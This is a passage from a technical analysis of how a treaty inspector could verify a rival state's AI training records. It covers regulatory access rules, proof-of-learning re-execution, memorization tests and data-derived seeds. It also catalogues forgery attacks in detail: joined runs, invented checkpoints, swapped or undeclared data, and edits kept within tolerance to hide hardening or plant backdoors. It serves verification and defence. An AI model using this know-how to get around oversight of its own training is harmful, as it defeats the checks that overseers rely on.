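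The European Union's AI Act comes closest. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance, which could plausibly include training logs. The Commission can fine a developer for false or incomplete answers. *Article 92*, in the same text, lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, evaluate the model itself, and lets the Commission request access to it through technical means, including source code.

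Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the weights, the code, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The regulation's article on access doesn't name intermediate checkpoints. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes them, since employees can open them, but a developer might reply that an old checkpoint isn't the model under evaluation.

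Two other parts of the regulation would be useful in a treaty. Developers must make sure that no technical constraint seriously impedes an evaluation, and a regulator could argue that hardening against fine-tuning is such a constraint. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. B would want the same protection for its attack examples, but would need a way to check that A had switched the logging off.

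The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them. These companies promise to give evaluation teams suitable access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, "if it exists", along with relevant training data. A checkpoint from before the hardening could well count as that version. The companies also promise enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. But it leaves much of this to the company's judgement of what is "appropriate", a term that Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not defining. They note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

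The chapter also tells companies to run lighter tests during development, at points they can define by time, computation or stage of training. They therefore need checkpoints at those points, but the chapter doesn't tell them to keep the files. The documents they must keep for ten years describe the model, its evaluations and its safety measures. Companies must also keep an internal register of every device and location that stores a model's weights, a security measure worth copying into a treaty. If A had to maintain such a register and commit to it regularly, B would know where A claims to keep its checkpoints and could check some of those places.

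The Illinois General Assembly's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It applies to companies with revenue above 500 million dollars that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In the engrossed bill, which preceded the final act, audits begin in 2028, and auditors get all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer can make them read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

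The bill's audit clause doesn't mention checkpoints, and an auditor might have trouble arguing that the audit required them. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework and the act's other rules on such frameworks, not what its models can do. An auditor would have little reason to ask about intermediate checkpoints unless the company had committed in its framework to testing them, in which case the auditor would have good reason to ask for the results and perhaps for the files.

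New York's RAISE Act would give an outsider less than the Illinois act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the Illinois act as closely following the amended New York law and adding the compulsory audit. According to Latham & Watkins, both states require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish reports on models, report serious incidents and file disclosure statements. None of these duties requires a developer to hand over a checkpoint.

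Some companies have promised more than these laws require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. An evaluator working inside a company during training would be well placed to record the hash of each checkpoint as the company saved it. But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't settle whether they may open or fine-tune intermediate checkpoints, or how long the company must keep them.

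A government that expects to sign a treaty could require its developers to start lodging hashes now. The hashes take up a few kilobytes and reveal no secrets, and they are the only part of the record that nobody can create afterwards. If A waits until the treaty is in force, it will have no way to show B that the checkpoints of its existing models are the ones it saved during training.

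## How can an inspector check that a checkpoint came from the declared training?

The hash of the day-53 checkpoint doesn't show how A made it. B's inspectors can test A's record by repeating some of the training. They load one checkpoint, run A's declared code on A's declared data, and see whether this produces the next checkpoint.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. A cryptographic proof that A's computers had followed the declared steps would be easier to check, but it takes far too long to produce. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite a system that needs 22 minutes to train an image classifier on a single batch of 16 inputs. In practice,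 inspectors have to repeat a sample of the segments and use tests that need less computing on the others.

### How proof-of-learning works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed this kind of check for disputes over stolen models. The developer who trained a model has a record of the training, while a thief has only the final weights. The thief would have to invent a record, and the aim was to make this cost at least as much as training the model. Between A and B, the method would go roughly like this:

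1. During training, A saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also logs which examples went into each step, the hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. A commits to this record.
3. B checks the starting weights. They must either look random or come with a training record of their own.
4. B measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and chooses some segments to repeat.
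5. For each chosen segment, A supplies the data and B checks it against the hashes. B then loads the first checkpoint with its optimizer state, trains for $k$ steps, and measures how far the result is from the declared next checkpoint.
6. If the distance is above an agreed tolerance, the segment fails.

Jia and colleagues check the starting weights with a standard statistical test of whether numbers come from a particular random distribution. The weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps in one image classifier and one step in another, when both were still barely better than guessing. A dishonest owner would therefore find it hard to pass off an ordinary half-trained model as a fresh start. Each extra record, such as one for a borrowed base model, makes an honest owner slightly more likely to fail by accident. If three records each have a 95% chance of passing,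 the chance that all three pass is 86%.

In step 4, Jia and colleagues choose the segments where the weights changed most. Honest training usually changes them in small steps, but a forger connecting two unrelated models needs a large jump somewhere. A would know this rule, though, so it could try to cheat only in segments with small changes.

For step 5, Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

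$$e_i=\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, $\hat W_i$ is the inspectors' result, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the distance between two sets of weights. The error is the distance between the inspectors' result and the declared one, divided by the average distance that the two runs moved the weights. If each run moved the weights by 10 units and they ended half a unit apart, the error is 0.05. An exact match gives 0, two runs in unrelated directions give about 1.4, and the maximum is 2. A segment is reproducible if the error stays below the tolerance $\epsilon$ in nearly every repetition.

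A match shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but B still has to read the code to find out what it does. A segment would pass if A openly declared its hardening, and it would also pass if the code copied ready-made weights out of a file falsely labelled as data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes the copying attack.

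### Why a treaty needs a stricter standard

Proof-of-learning protects only against forgers who spend less computation than the original training took. Assuming a forger will spend less is reasonable for thieves, who steal a model to avoid the cost of training one. But a state that wants to hide a model's dangerous skill might be willing to pay for a second training run to produce a record that shows no sign of it.

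Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which should hold against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. It requires faithfulness, meaning that the declared training really produces the declared checkpoints, and uniqueness, meaning that the owner can't find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. An inspector can test faithfulness by re-running training. Uniqueness depends on rules about how the owner starts and orders the training, such as requiring a random seed that the owner can't choose freely.

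No protocol yet provably meets this standard. Choi and colleagues offer theirs as a set of practical tests, and they accept that inspectors who check only a small part of a run will almost certainly miss a record that is false about only a few examples. This weakness matters for B because a few dozen examples were enough to remove the refusals from some published models.

B's task would be easier if B could account for nearly all the work done by A's processors. A would then have little computing power left for a forgery, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the problem would be closer to ordinary proof-of-learning.

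### Why two identical runs end differently

Even if A is honest, the inspectors' result usually won't match the declared checkpoint exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor split them differently. Srivastava and colleagues say that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order.

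These differences start tiny and grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then trained it again with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The two final models were 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. When the researchers repeated single steps, the gap was only 0.1% of that distance. B therefore can't expect to reproduce A's model by repeating sixty days of training from the first checkpoint. It has to check each segment separately, starting from that segment's declared checkpoint, so that the differences don't build up.

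The two states also have to agree on a tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the processors, the model, the data and the length of the segments, so they would need to measure the noise beforehand, perhaps by training a harmless model several times. If the tolerance is too tight, honest owners will fail. For example, if noise pushes 1% of honest segments over the limit and B repeats 60 segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^{60}$, or about 45%. B should therefore repeat a failed segment several times before accusing A, as Choi and colleagues recommend.

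In their experiments, the noise was small enough for the method to work. They added undeclared computer code, amounting to 5% of the data, to one segment of a small language model's training. The gap between the repeated and declared weights was then clearly larger than the gap between repeated honest runs.

But any tolerance leaves A some room to cheat. With a tolerance of 0.05, A could shift each declared checkpoint by about 5% of the distance the weights moved in that segment. If A shifted all 500 checkpoints in the same direction, the shifts could add up to as much as the movement of 25 segments. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving about one segment's movement. These estimates are rough, since later training could enlarge or undo the shifts. B could look for this cheating by checking whether the differences between its repeated segments and A's declared checkpoints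 point in the same direction.

### Could A make its training exactly repeatable?

If A could repeat its training bit for bit, B could set the tolerance to zero. PyTorch, the software library that Jia and colleagues used, has settings that remove some of the randomness. With these settings, a repeat of the small classifier's whole run ended 57% as far from the original as an independently trained model, compared with 96% without them. The settings did not bring the repeat closer to the original for a larger classifier. They required much more computation and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. For the small classifier, checking shorter segments of about 390 steps gave a closer match without slowing training.

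Settings like these work, at best, on one type of processor. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on three types of Nvidia processor by having the owner keep a log of how some results were rounded. The owner's software calculates each intermediate result with 64-bit numbers and rounds it to 32 bits. Results from different processors usually differ only in the last few digits, so rounding removes most of the differences. Occasionally, two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 would when rounding to whole numbers. When a result is close to a boundary, the owner's software logs which way it rounded, and the inspectors' software rounds the same way.

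They used this to reproduce the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of a GPT-2 language model with 117 million. Their method needed less than a hundredth of the storage that proof-of-learning would need to compare the weights at every step. But the owner has to calculate with more precision than the finished model needs, which is slow on processors designed for AI. A's model would also probably be thousands of times larger than either of these.

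Exact repetition would also help the two states settle disputes. Suppose B repeats a segment of 1,000 steps and gets a different result, and A says B made a mistake. Both sides hash their weights after every step. They then use repeated halving, as in the search for the start of the hardening, to find the first step where their hashes differ, which takes about ten comparisons. A third country could repeat that one step to see who was right. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, an owner who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

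AI developers also have commercial reasons to want repeatable calculations. A paper by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The main cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes how the processors split their sums. The company published versions of the main operations that give the same result for any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a program for running language models at high speed. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, repeatable calculations can also make reinforcement learning more stable. Without them, the model in effect learns from the outputs of a slightly different model.

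These tools make text generation repeatable, but that is only part of training. Google DeepMind provides better evidence that a leading developer could repeat its training exactly. Baker and colleagues note that it trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic computing infrastructure. It used Google's own processors, which have long been suited to deterministic computation. On Nvidia's processors, fixing the order of operations can slow down computation.

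B also may not have a cluster like A's on which to repeat the training. Choi and colleagues suggest that the owner could repeat a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints much more often. If A divided a three-hour segment into 100 pieces, each would take less than two minutes on A's cluster. B could then repeat one piece in about three hours on a cluster a hundredth of the size. But the cheating could be in any of the 100 pieces, so B would still have to decide which ones to check.

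### Which segments should the inspectors repeat?

If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and B repeats $n$ of them at random, the chance of including at least one false segment is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the segments are false and B repeats 60 at random, the chance that B repeats at least one false segment is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. In A's run of 500 segments, 5% is three days of training, so B would probably catch A if A had disguised three days of hardening as something else. A single day is only about eight segments, and 60 random choices would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 12%, and B would have to repeat 475 segments, nearly the whole run, to raise it to 95%.

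Sixty segments are already 12% of the run and would take about a week on a cluster as large as A's. Late hardening can be short enough for a random sample to miss, so B should choose many of its segments deliberately.

The segments between the day-53 checkpoint and the submitted model are the best place to start. If the day-53 file came from a weaker model, the record must switch from one model to the other somewhere in these segments, and honest training wouldn't produce that switch. The last week contains about 58 segments. B could repeat all of them with slightly less compute than 60 random ones would take, and would be certain to include any such switch. If every segment passed, B would have strong evidence that the submitted model descends from the day-53 checkpoint, which it needs before it can use that checkpoint to set a ceiling.

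This would also make it hard for A to disguise hardening done in the last week. If A had recorded the hardening as ordinary training, the inspectors would repeat the ordinary training and get different weights. A would have to declare the hardening or risk failing the inspection.

B also has to check the 442 segments before day 53, because A may have hardened the model earlier. B can't repeat them all, so it should repeat those where the score after fine-tuning drops, where the weights moved unusually far, or where A changed the code or began a new stage, plus some chosen at random.

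Choi and colleagues' full protocol similarly combines targeted and random selection. Inspectors run tests that need little compute on every segment and list the suspicious ones to rerun. They then add a random sample to learn what a normal segment looks like. This sample matters because if an owner cheated a little in every segment, no segment would stand out.

### Testing whether a checkpoint remembers its data

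One of these tests uses the fact that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen. If A trained on the declared data between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict that data unusually well.

Choi and colleagues define the memorization of a text $d$ by a checkpoint $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\mathbb{E}_{d'\in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d',W)\big]-\mathcal{L}(d,W)$$

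$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $D_v$ is a set of texts that the owner kept out of training. The first term is the average loss on those texts, so $\mathcal{M}$ is positive when the model predicts $d$ better than typical unseen text. Some texts are easy to predict anyway. To allow for this, the test looks at how much memorization changed during the segment:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d,i)=\mathcal{M}(d,W_i)-\mathcal{M}(d,W_{i-1})$$

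For example, suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.00 at both checkpoints, and the loss on $d$ falls from 3.05 to 2.95. Memorization rises from −0.05 to 0.05, a change of 0.10.

The main experiment used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and measured how well each had memorized the data from each segment. On average, memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then faded gradually. When they arranged the data in a false order, the pattern disappeared. They found the same pattern in the 70-million, 410-million and 1-billion-weight versions of Pythia, a family of published models whose training order is public.

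B could test this statistically by choosing 100 texts from a declared segment and counting how many have a larger $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ than the median for A's training data as a whole. If the declared order is false, about 50 should exceed the median. If 70 do, B can be confident that the segment matches its checkpoint, since chance would produce a count that high only about four times in 100,000.

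The test takes much less computation than repeating the training. For each segment, inspectors calculate the loss on four samples, each 1% as large as the segment's data. Calculating the loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the test takes $4\times1\%\div3$, or about 1.3%, of the computation used for the training run. Re-executing 60 of A's 500 segments would add another 12%. Choi and colleagues could sometimes see the effect with samples a tenth as large.

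The test is less reliable for detecting late hardening, because memorization is harder to detect near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, texts from a segment were almost indistinguishable from unseen texts. The effect was still clear at the end of training in the model with 1 billion weights, so it may be even clearer in a model the size of A's. But none of these experiments used a model nearly that large, and Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always memorize recent data in this way.

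B also can't test for texts it doesn't have. If A trained on all the declared data and added secret hardening data, the checkpoint would still show memorization of the declared data and pass the test. B would have to repeat the segment to detect the addition.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so A can't fix the order of the data before training begins. Choi and colleagues' protocol depends on a fixed random order for uniqueness, and they say it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because A would probably use reinforcement learning to teach its model long tasks such as breaking into networks.

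B can still repeat the updates if A saved the rollouts and scores. Inspectors load a checkpoint, train it on the saved rollouts, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. They can also rerun A's scoring program to check the scores. Matching weights show that these rollouts lead to the declared checkpoint, but A could have taken the rollouts from another model and claimed that its own model wrote them.

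Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check where a model's outputs came from by running the model again on a random sample of prompts and seeing whether it produces the same outputs. They suggest this for models in everyday use, but B could also apply it to rollouts. The weights change with every update, so B would first have to repeat the updates between the last checkpoint before the rollout and the rollout itself, then run the model with the saved random seed.

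B could check many more rollouts than segments. If 1% of A's rollouts were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false rollout. If only one in 10,000 were false, B would need to sample 30,000 for the same chance, which is still only 0.03% of a hundred million. B could save work by taking many rollouts from the same few segments, because it would have to repeat fewer updates, but it could then miss false rollouts in other segments.

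Exact repetition is especially important here. A tiny rounding difference can change one word in a rollout, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different. Baker and colleagues list six possible causes of such differences and a remedy for each:

| Why a repeated output may differ | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software chooses words partly at random | Save the random seed and use it again |
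| Other prompts in the batch affect which part of the model handles this one | Repeat the whole batch |
| The processor adds numbers in a different order | Use whole-number arithmetic or a fixed order |
| A result is too large to store, and the way the software handles this depends on the order of addition | Use a method that doesn't depend on the order |
| The two sides' programs round differently | Use the same rounding rules |
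| A hardware fault changes a value | Repeat the calculation |

A would have to take most of these precautions while generating the rollouts, so the treaty would need to require them from the start. If exact repetition proved too difficult, B could give the model the saved rollout and check how likely the model was to choose each word. That way, one small difference would not affect the rest of the comparison. This check would provide weaker evidence than exact repetition, because a similar model might have chosen many of the same words.

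Some rollouts also depend on things outside the model, such as a practice network that the model attacks. The network's responses affect the model's next action and may vary with timing, so A would also need to save those responses, and B would need a copy of the network to check that they were realistic.

Even genuine rollouts could mislead B, because A could run the model on the same task a thousand times and keep only the attempts that suited it. Developers often discard rollouts for ordinary reasons, so B would want A to commit to the discarded ones too. Baker and colleagues also suggest making outputs depend on a number that the inspectors supply. If B sent A a new number every hour and A's software used it to choose the random seeds, A could not have prepared those rollouts in advance. If A also had to submit the rollouts' hashes before the next number arrived, it would have less than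 an hour to search for ones that suited it.

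## How could training records be forged, and which forgeries are caught?

A would know roughly which checks B's inspectors planned to run and could try to forge a record that passes them. Judging by published experiments, B would catch most crude forgeries, such as a file from another model slipped into the record. B would struggle most with very small changes and with what A did during reinforcement learning.

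Re-execution can show that a record matches the declared training. Choi and colleagues also require the record to be unique, meaning that A can't find a second dataset that would actually produce the same final weights. Suppose A declared that its run started from the finished, hardened weights and that later training barely changed them. Every segment of that record could pass re-execution, but B would learn nothing about where the weights came from.

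### Tying the record to one dataset

If A could freely choose its starting weights, it could pick some that were already close to the model it wanted to end up with. If it could freely choose the order of its data, it could arrange the texts so that each update pushed the weights in a useful direction. Choi and colleagues take both choices away by calculating a seed from the dataset itself:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

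Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the texts, $H$ hashes them and $\|$ joins them, as in the chain of commitments. The owner picks $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, so it can run several experiments on the same data. Public programs turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the texts. The last texts in that order stay out of training and serve as the unseen texts for the memorization test, so A can't choose those either.

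Suppose A trained on a dataset that included guides to attacking networks, and now wants to declare it without them. Removing even one guide changes the seed, which gives different starting weights and a completely different order of training texts. But A's real checkpoints fit the old order, because each one best predicts the texts it had just trained on. When B's inspectors work out the order from the declared data, the checkpoints don't match it. A could try about 4.3 billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ to get the old order back, but this wouldn't help, since even twenty texts have 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

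A different random start might still lead to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues argue that this is extremely unlikely. The units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent arrangements. Training from a random start is equally likely to end near any of them, so if the arrangements lie far apart, the chance of ending near a particular one is tiny. The argument is informal, and it fails for very simple models, which reach about the same weights from any start.

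The method also works for later stages, as long as the owner has the whole dataset before the stage begins. The owner calculates a new seed for each dataset and continues training from the existing weights. The memorization test can show only which segment a text belongs to, not its exact position, so the owner has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

The method fails in reinforcement learning, because A can't calculate a seed from rollouts it doesn't have yet. It could calculate one for each new round of rollouts, but a developer may use a round for only one or a few updates, which leaves little to shuffle. A would also know the current weights when it decided which rollouts to keep, so it could choose ones that pushed the model in the direction A wanted. Training that uses several models together has the same problem.

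Even in pretraining, A could declare one dataset, train on it in the correct order, and secretly train on other data as well. The seed doesn't prevent this, so B needs other tests to detect it.

### Joined runs, invented checkpoints, and false lists of data

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of forgery, mostly on their small GPT-2 model with 18 checkpoints. The table shows how B could detect each one.

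| Forgery | Size of the weight changes | Memorization test | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Sudden jump at the join | Memory of earlier data stops at the join | Should fail at the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | Can look normal | The usual pattern is missing | Should fail |
| Training on undeclared data | Often a spike | Misses it | Shows a clear mismatch |
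| Skipping declared data | No spike if undeclared data fill the gap | Gives a warning | Should confirm the warning |

An owner can join the records of two training runs to hide what the second model learned before the join. In the experiment, the record switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly there, which would lead an inspector to repeat that segment of training. An inspector could also find this forgery without repeating any training, because the checkpoints after the join showed no sign of training on the data recorded before it, whereas such signs normally fade gradually.

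A forger can hide the jump by inventing checkpoints that move from one model to the other in small, even steps. The researchers did this from the fifth GPT-2 checkpoint to the last, choosing the steps so that the loss curve on unseen text overlapped the honest one. But the invented checkpoints had not memorized the data they had supposedly just been trained on, and the inspectors' test detected this using only 1% of the data. The same happened with a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. A forger could give each invented checkpoint some real training on the declared data, but this would move the weights further and might produce a new spike.

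Undeclared data concern B most, because A could use them to harden a model in secret. The researchers tested two additions, the 5% of computer code described earlier and 50% more web text, each time altering one segment near the start, middle or end of training. The memorization test missed both, as expected. The weight changes spiked in the altered segment, and re-execution confirmed that something was wrong.

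They repeated this on the smallest Pythia model, adding only about 3% more text of the same kind. Re-execution still revealed the addition, but they report a visible spike only for the segment in the middle of the run. B therefore shouldn't count on weight changes to reveal hardening in the last week.

The test for skipped data compares the segment's texts with texts that the model never saw. Inspectors measure how much the model's memory of each text grew during the segment, and find the level that 10% of the unseen texts fall below. If the owner trained on the whole segment, far fewer than 10% of its texts should fall below that level. They then calculate

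$$\lambda=\frac{\text{share of the segment's texts below the level}}{\text{share of unseen texts below the level}}$$

Texts that the owner skipped behave like unseen ones, so $\lambda$ estimates an upper limit on the fraction skipped. If 4% of the segment's texts fall below the level, the owner skipped at most about 40% of the segment's texts. In the GPT-2 experiments, $\lambda$ was close to zero for honestly reported segments and clearly higher when the owner had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. The method also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but not on the smallest. Because $\lambda$ is only an upper limit, a high value doesn't prove cheating, and inspectors would still have to repeat the segment's training.

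A would have little reason only to skip data, but skipping can help hide additions. If A leaves out as much declared data as it secretly adds, the model trains on the expected amount of data and the weight changes look normal.

### Swapping the data in a true record

A forger can also leave every checkpoint unchanged and falsify only the list of training data. The forger replaces the examples in a batch, the group used for one update, with others that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. When inspectors repeat the update with the false batch, they get almost the declared result, and the forger blames the difference on rounding. Earlier research had suggested that inspectors could not distinguish this difference from real rounding error.

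Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that the mismatches caused by swapping training data can usually be distinguished from ordinary rounding errors. They repeated the training of four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, to measure the rounding errors, then applied the published swapping methods. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times as large as the biggest rounding error. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in AI training, it was still about 100 times as large.

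Swapping a single example was harder to detect. In a batch of 100 examples trained with bfloat16, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than the rounding error. The size of the mismatch depended on how much the model still had to learn from the example. Late in training, many examples hardly change the weights, so a forger can replace one with another that also hardly changes them. Large language models train on very large batches, so A might be able to swap a few texts in each batch without a noticeable mismatch.

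These results also depend on a strict tolerance, which is hard to set when the two sides have different types of processor. When Suliman and colleagues repeated the training of one small image classifier, the rounding error was about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of processor and $10^{-7}$ on another. With settings meant to make training repeatable, the error fell to zero on the same type but rose to $10^{-6}$ on the other. B would therefore have to measure the error on A's type of processor as well as its own.

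A perfect swap, which leaves no mismatch, seems much harder. Suliman and colleagues proved that, for simple networks, no two different single examples produce exactly the same update. Larger batches can have infinitely many perfect substitutes, but only if the examples may contain any numbers. Real images have whole-number brightness levels, and the researchers knew of no efficient way to find substitutes that obey this rule. They suspect the search may be infeasible. Text is probably no easier, since a forger can only replace whole tokens.

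For data that A had before training, an early commitment already rules out swapping. Choi and colleagues' seed gives similar protection even without one.

### Changes too small to notice

Choi and colleagues say that their tests would miss very small edits to the weights, or a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. An owner could use either to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. The owner might also shrink a suspicious weight change by training for a while at a lower learning rate than declared, or combine several forgeries so that each hides the signs of another. Re-execution could still catch some of these forgeries if inspectors happened to choose the right segment, but they could no longer rely on the quicker tests to find it.

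Small additions to the training data may matter even more for large models. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite research finding that the number of examples needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow. Those examples would be a tiny fraction of a leading model's training data.

This is less of a problem for B if A wants the model to resist fine-tuning than if A only wants to hide a skill. With a few undeclared examples, A could perhaps hide a skill behind a password, but B's fine-tuning would probably unlock it. Published ways of making a model resist fine-tuning take much more training. TAR, for example, uses 750 updates. The more A has to change, the harder it is to keep the change within B's tolerance. But none of these researchers tested secret hardening, and A might have a method that needs far fewer updates.

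### Newer attacks and defences

Proof-of-learning, the 2021 method behind many of these checks, is weaker than its developers first believed. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that it accepted some false records that took less computation to make than training the model.

More recent work has tested forgers who know the inspectors' tolerance and stay within it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company followed instructions. The paper's most capable forger steered the model toward chosen wrong answers as far as the tolerance allowed. This could change those answers while barely affecting ordinary benchmark scores. The forger got past both the memorization test and proof-of-learning, each in at least one setting. Proof-of-learning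 failed even when the record contained a checkpoint for every update.

This result is a serious concern for B, because proof-of-learning compares weights much as B would. It doesn't prove that Choi and colleagues' whole protocol would fail, since that protocol combines the memorization test with re-execution, and Su and colleagues say they compared their method with a memorization method. But neither test was designed to catch a small, deliberate change that stays within the tolerance.

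Su and colleagues propose a stricter comparison. Inspectors repeat a segment as before, then use the same batch to calculate a gradient, the direction in which the batch would push each weight, for both their own result and the declared checkpoint. They compare the full spread of differences between the two gradients, because a single overall distance can miss a large change to a few weights. The researchers set the limit on acceptable differences by repeating honest training on ten types of processor.

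None of the attacks they tried got past this check, even with 2,000 updates between checkpoints. Under the strictest version of the limit, at most 0.43% of checks on honest training failed. The largest language model they used had 4 billion weights, and training changed only some of them. They left out forgeries of the optimizer state, which B would have to check separately because it affects every later update. In their setting, the customer writes the training instructions, whereas A would write its own and could include the hardening in them.

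Liu and Sharma record every update as it happens, instead of relying on checkpoints hours apart. At each update, their software saves hashes of the data and the optimizer state, along with a short fingerprint of the weights. It makes the fingerprint by multiplying each block of weights $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns. If a forger changes the weights by $\Delta$, the fingerprint stays the same only if

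$$(\theta+\Delta)Q=\theta Q,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \Delta Q=0$$

If $Q$ has 50 columns, a forger who edits a row of $\theta$ must change more than 50 of its weights to keep the fingerprint the same, so the fingerprint catches any edit to just a few weights. The software also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they followed the declared method.

In experiments on a model with 100 million weights, the method almost always caught added, missing and replaced text if there was enough of it to poison a model. The software detected every attempt by the researchers to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint. They also confirmed that the memorization test can't reliably detect added data.

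B's chance of catching hidden hardening would depend on how many false updates it took. If A disguised $k$ false updates as declared ones, and the software repeated each update with 1% probability, the chance of catching at least one would be $1-0.99^k$. This is 99.9% for the 750 updates that TAR used, but only 39% for 50 updates.

Recording every update slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%, which would add about eleven days to A's sixty-day run. A more basic difficulty is that the practical version depends on a small program that runs on the owner's machines, and the owner must not be able to copy, imitate or alter it. This may be a fair assumption for academics proving that they trained a model properly, but a state with full control of the machines would have the time and skills to attack the program. B would probably insist on recording the fingerprints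 on its own computer inside A's data centre, and on choosing the random updates itself.

A third approach avoids re-execution, so a forger can't exploit the tolerance that re-execution requires. In *PoLO* (2025), the owner hides a watermark in each checkpoint, calculated from the previous checkpoint. Inspectors check that the watermark is correct and that the model still performs well enough. But B would learn very little from a correct watermark about which data A used, and A could add watermarks to a hardened model as easily as to any other.

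### Passing off a hardened checkpoint as an early one

A's false day-53 checkpoint has to fit into a record that starts with random weights and ends with the submitted model. This makes the forgery much harder than if B looked only at the day-53 file.

If the file comes from a weaker model, A has to join two runs somewhere in the last week, where B would already be repeating all 58 segments. A could invent checkpoints to spread the jump between the runs over those segments, but that shouldn't pass B's check. To pass, A would need to declare data that really turn the weaker model into the submitted one, and nobody has shown how to find such data for a large language model.

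A might instead harden a copy of its real day-53 checkpoint and commit to the copy. The declared training before day 53 would then not produce the hardened copy, and the declared training after day 53, run from that copy, would not produce A's next real checkpoint. B could find both mismatches by repeating the training segments just before and after the hardened checkpoint. B should do this for every checkpoint on which it bases a ceiling, since two segments take only about six hours on a cluster as large as A's.

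A could avoid the second mismatch by continuing training from the hardened copy. The hardening would then be part of the submitted model's real history, and A would be lying only about when the hardening began. The same is true if A hardened the model on day 20 and recorded this as ordinary training. B could then detect the hardening only by repeating the right earlier segments, and if A had added it gradually, each segment might stay within the tolerance.

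A might also relabel the finished, hardened model as an early checkpoint and invent a history for it. Because the dataset fixes the starting weights, A couldn't start the run near the finished model and would have to invent nearly the whole run. Both the memorization test and a random sample of segments should expose that.

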